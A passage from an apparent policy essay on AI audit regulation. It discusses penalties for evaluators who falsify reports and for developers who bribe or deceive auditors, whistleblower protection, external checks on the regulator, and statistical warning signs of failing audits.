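Taking back the fee isn't enough to deter lying. A 20% chance of losing $3 million is an expected loss of $600,000, much less than the evaluator gains by keeping its client. Most of the deterrent has to come from losing future work, so it will be weak for an evaluator that expects to leave the business soon. Barring individuals from the field helps in that case, since they may want to keep working in it after their employer closes.

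Severe penalties also discourage people from becoming evaluators. Losing many of them would harm a new field, which is another reason to reserve the harshest penalties for deliberate misconduct.

### Penalties for developers that mislead auditors

Only a penalty on the developer could be large enough to deter it from buying a false report worth $500 million. The same penalty should apply if the developer deceives an honest auditor, for instance by supplying a weaker version of the model or deleting records. Otherwise deception would be a cheaper way to get the same report.

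Some deception will get past even a good auditor. Brundage and colleagues define a highest level of audit that could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say it isn't feasible yet. A rule that punished auditors for every false report would therefore sometimes punish good auditors whom the company had deceived.

Europe's maximum fine for misleading the bodies that certify products might be too low to deter an AI developer with hundreds of millions at stake. The penalty could instead grow with what the developer gained, or include a long delay in releasing the model.

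The main objection is that developers would have their lawyers approve every answer and would volunteer nothing. It would help to give developers a short period to correct mistakes without penalty, as long as it ended before the regulator announced which findings it would re-test.

The law can offer leniency to an auditor who promptly reports a bribe. It should be more careful about offering the same to the developer, which could then control the auditor by threatening to expose the bribe.

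### Staff who report what they know

The people who arrange a bribe know about it even if re-tests never reveal it. In the $500 million example, if protected reporting raised the chance of exposing a purchased report from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the developer would fall from about $2.5 billion to about $1 billion.

Whistleblower protection should cover contractors and former employees of both the developer and the auditor. They need a public official cleared to receive confidential information, so that they don't have to choose between staying silent and leaking it. Protection should also cover someone who honestly reports a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

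Legal protection may do little for a whistleblower on a small team. If only four people knew about a deleted result and an investigator asks for it a week after one of them reports it, the company will have a good idea who talked. Random re-checks provide some of the cover that Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend, because the investigator might have come without a report.

Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so the regulator should treat a report as a reason to examine the records, not as proof of an offence.

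### Checking the regulator

A regulator with a fixed re-check rate can still do poor re-checks, drop inconvenient findings or fail to punish anyone. It should publish how many findings it re-tested, how often the results differed and what it did in response. If it removes a finding after a company objects, it should record who objected and why. These steps would have helped settle the doubts about this year's unusually good inspection results for American accounting firms.

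An independent public auditor could also reopen a random sample of the regulator's closed cases, as New York's Comptroller did with the city's checks on hiring software. The legislature should require the regulator to respond publicly within a fixed time, since these auditors usually can't impose penalties.

For technical work, another country's testing institute might repeat some of the regulator's tests. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, British, Australian and European Union staff ran the same hacking tests on the same two models. But both models were openly available, and a developer and its government would be much more reluctant to share an unreleased model with another country.

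Many countries couldn't do this at present. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks for the joint exercise and helped analyse the results, but Adan and colleagues found no record that they had run the models themselves.

Every outside check costs money and gives more people access to sensitive information. A small yearly sample might be enough, especially if the regulator can't predict which cases it will include.

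### Signs of failure

Evaluators who fear punishment for honest mistakes may start copying the same caveats into every report. Readers learn almost nothing about a particular evaluation from a caveat that would fit any report, such as that no evaluation can rule out all risks. A useful caveat is specific, for example that the team had two days with the model and couldn't test it with internet access. A regulator could look for copied caveats by comparing the wording of reports on different developers, and ask evaluators to explain passages that never change.

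Auditors leaving the field might be a bad sign, depending on who leaves. After the United States tightened the rules for accountants, the small firms that left were worse on average than those that stayed. If the AI evaluators who leave have done well in re-checks, the penalties are probably too harsh or too unpredictable. The regulator should ask them why they left and check whether new evaluators are replacing them.

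Uniformly clean reports could mean that developers have improved or that auditors have stopped looking. In Gujarat, a suspicious number of reported pollution readings fell just below the legal limit. An AI regulator should likewise look for results that cluster just below the threshold that would require a developer to delay a release, then compare those results with its own re-tests and with what happens after release.

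Too few disagreements in re-checks can also be a warning sign. If honest teams disagree on 5% of findings by chance and the regulator re-tests 70 findings in a year, it should expect three or four disagreements and would have only about a 3% chance of seeing none. A year without any would suggest that the re-checkers were copying the original results, or that somebody had told the auditors which findings would be re-tested.
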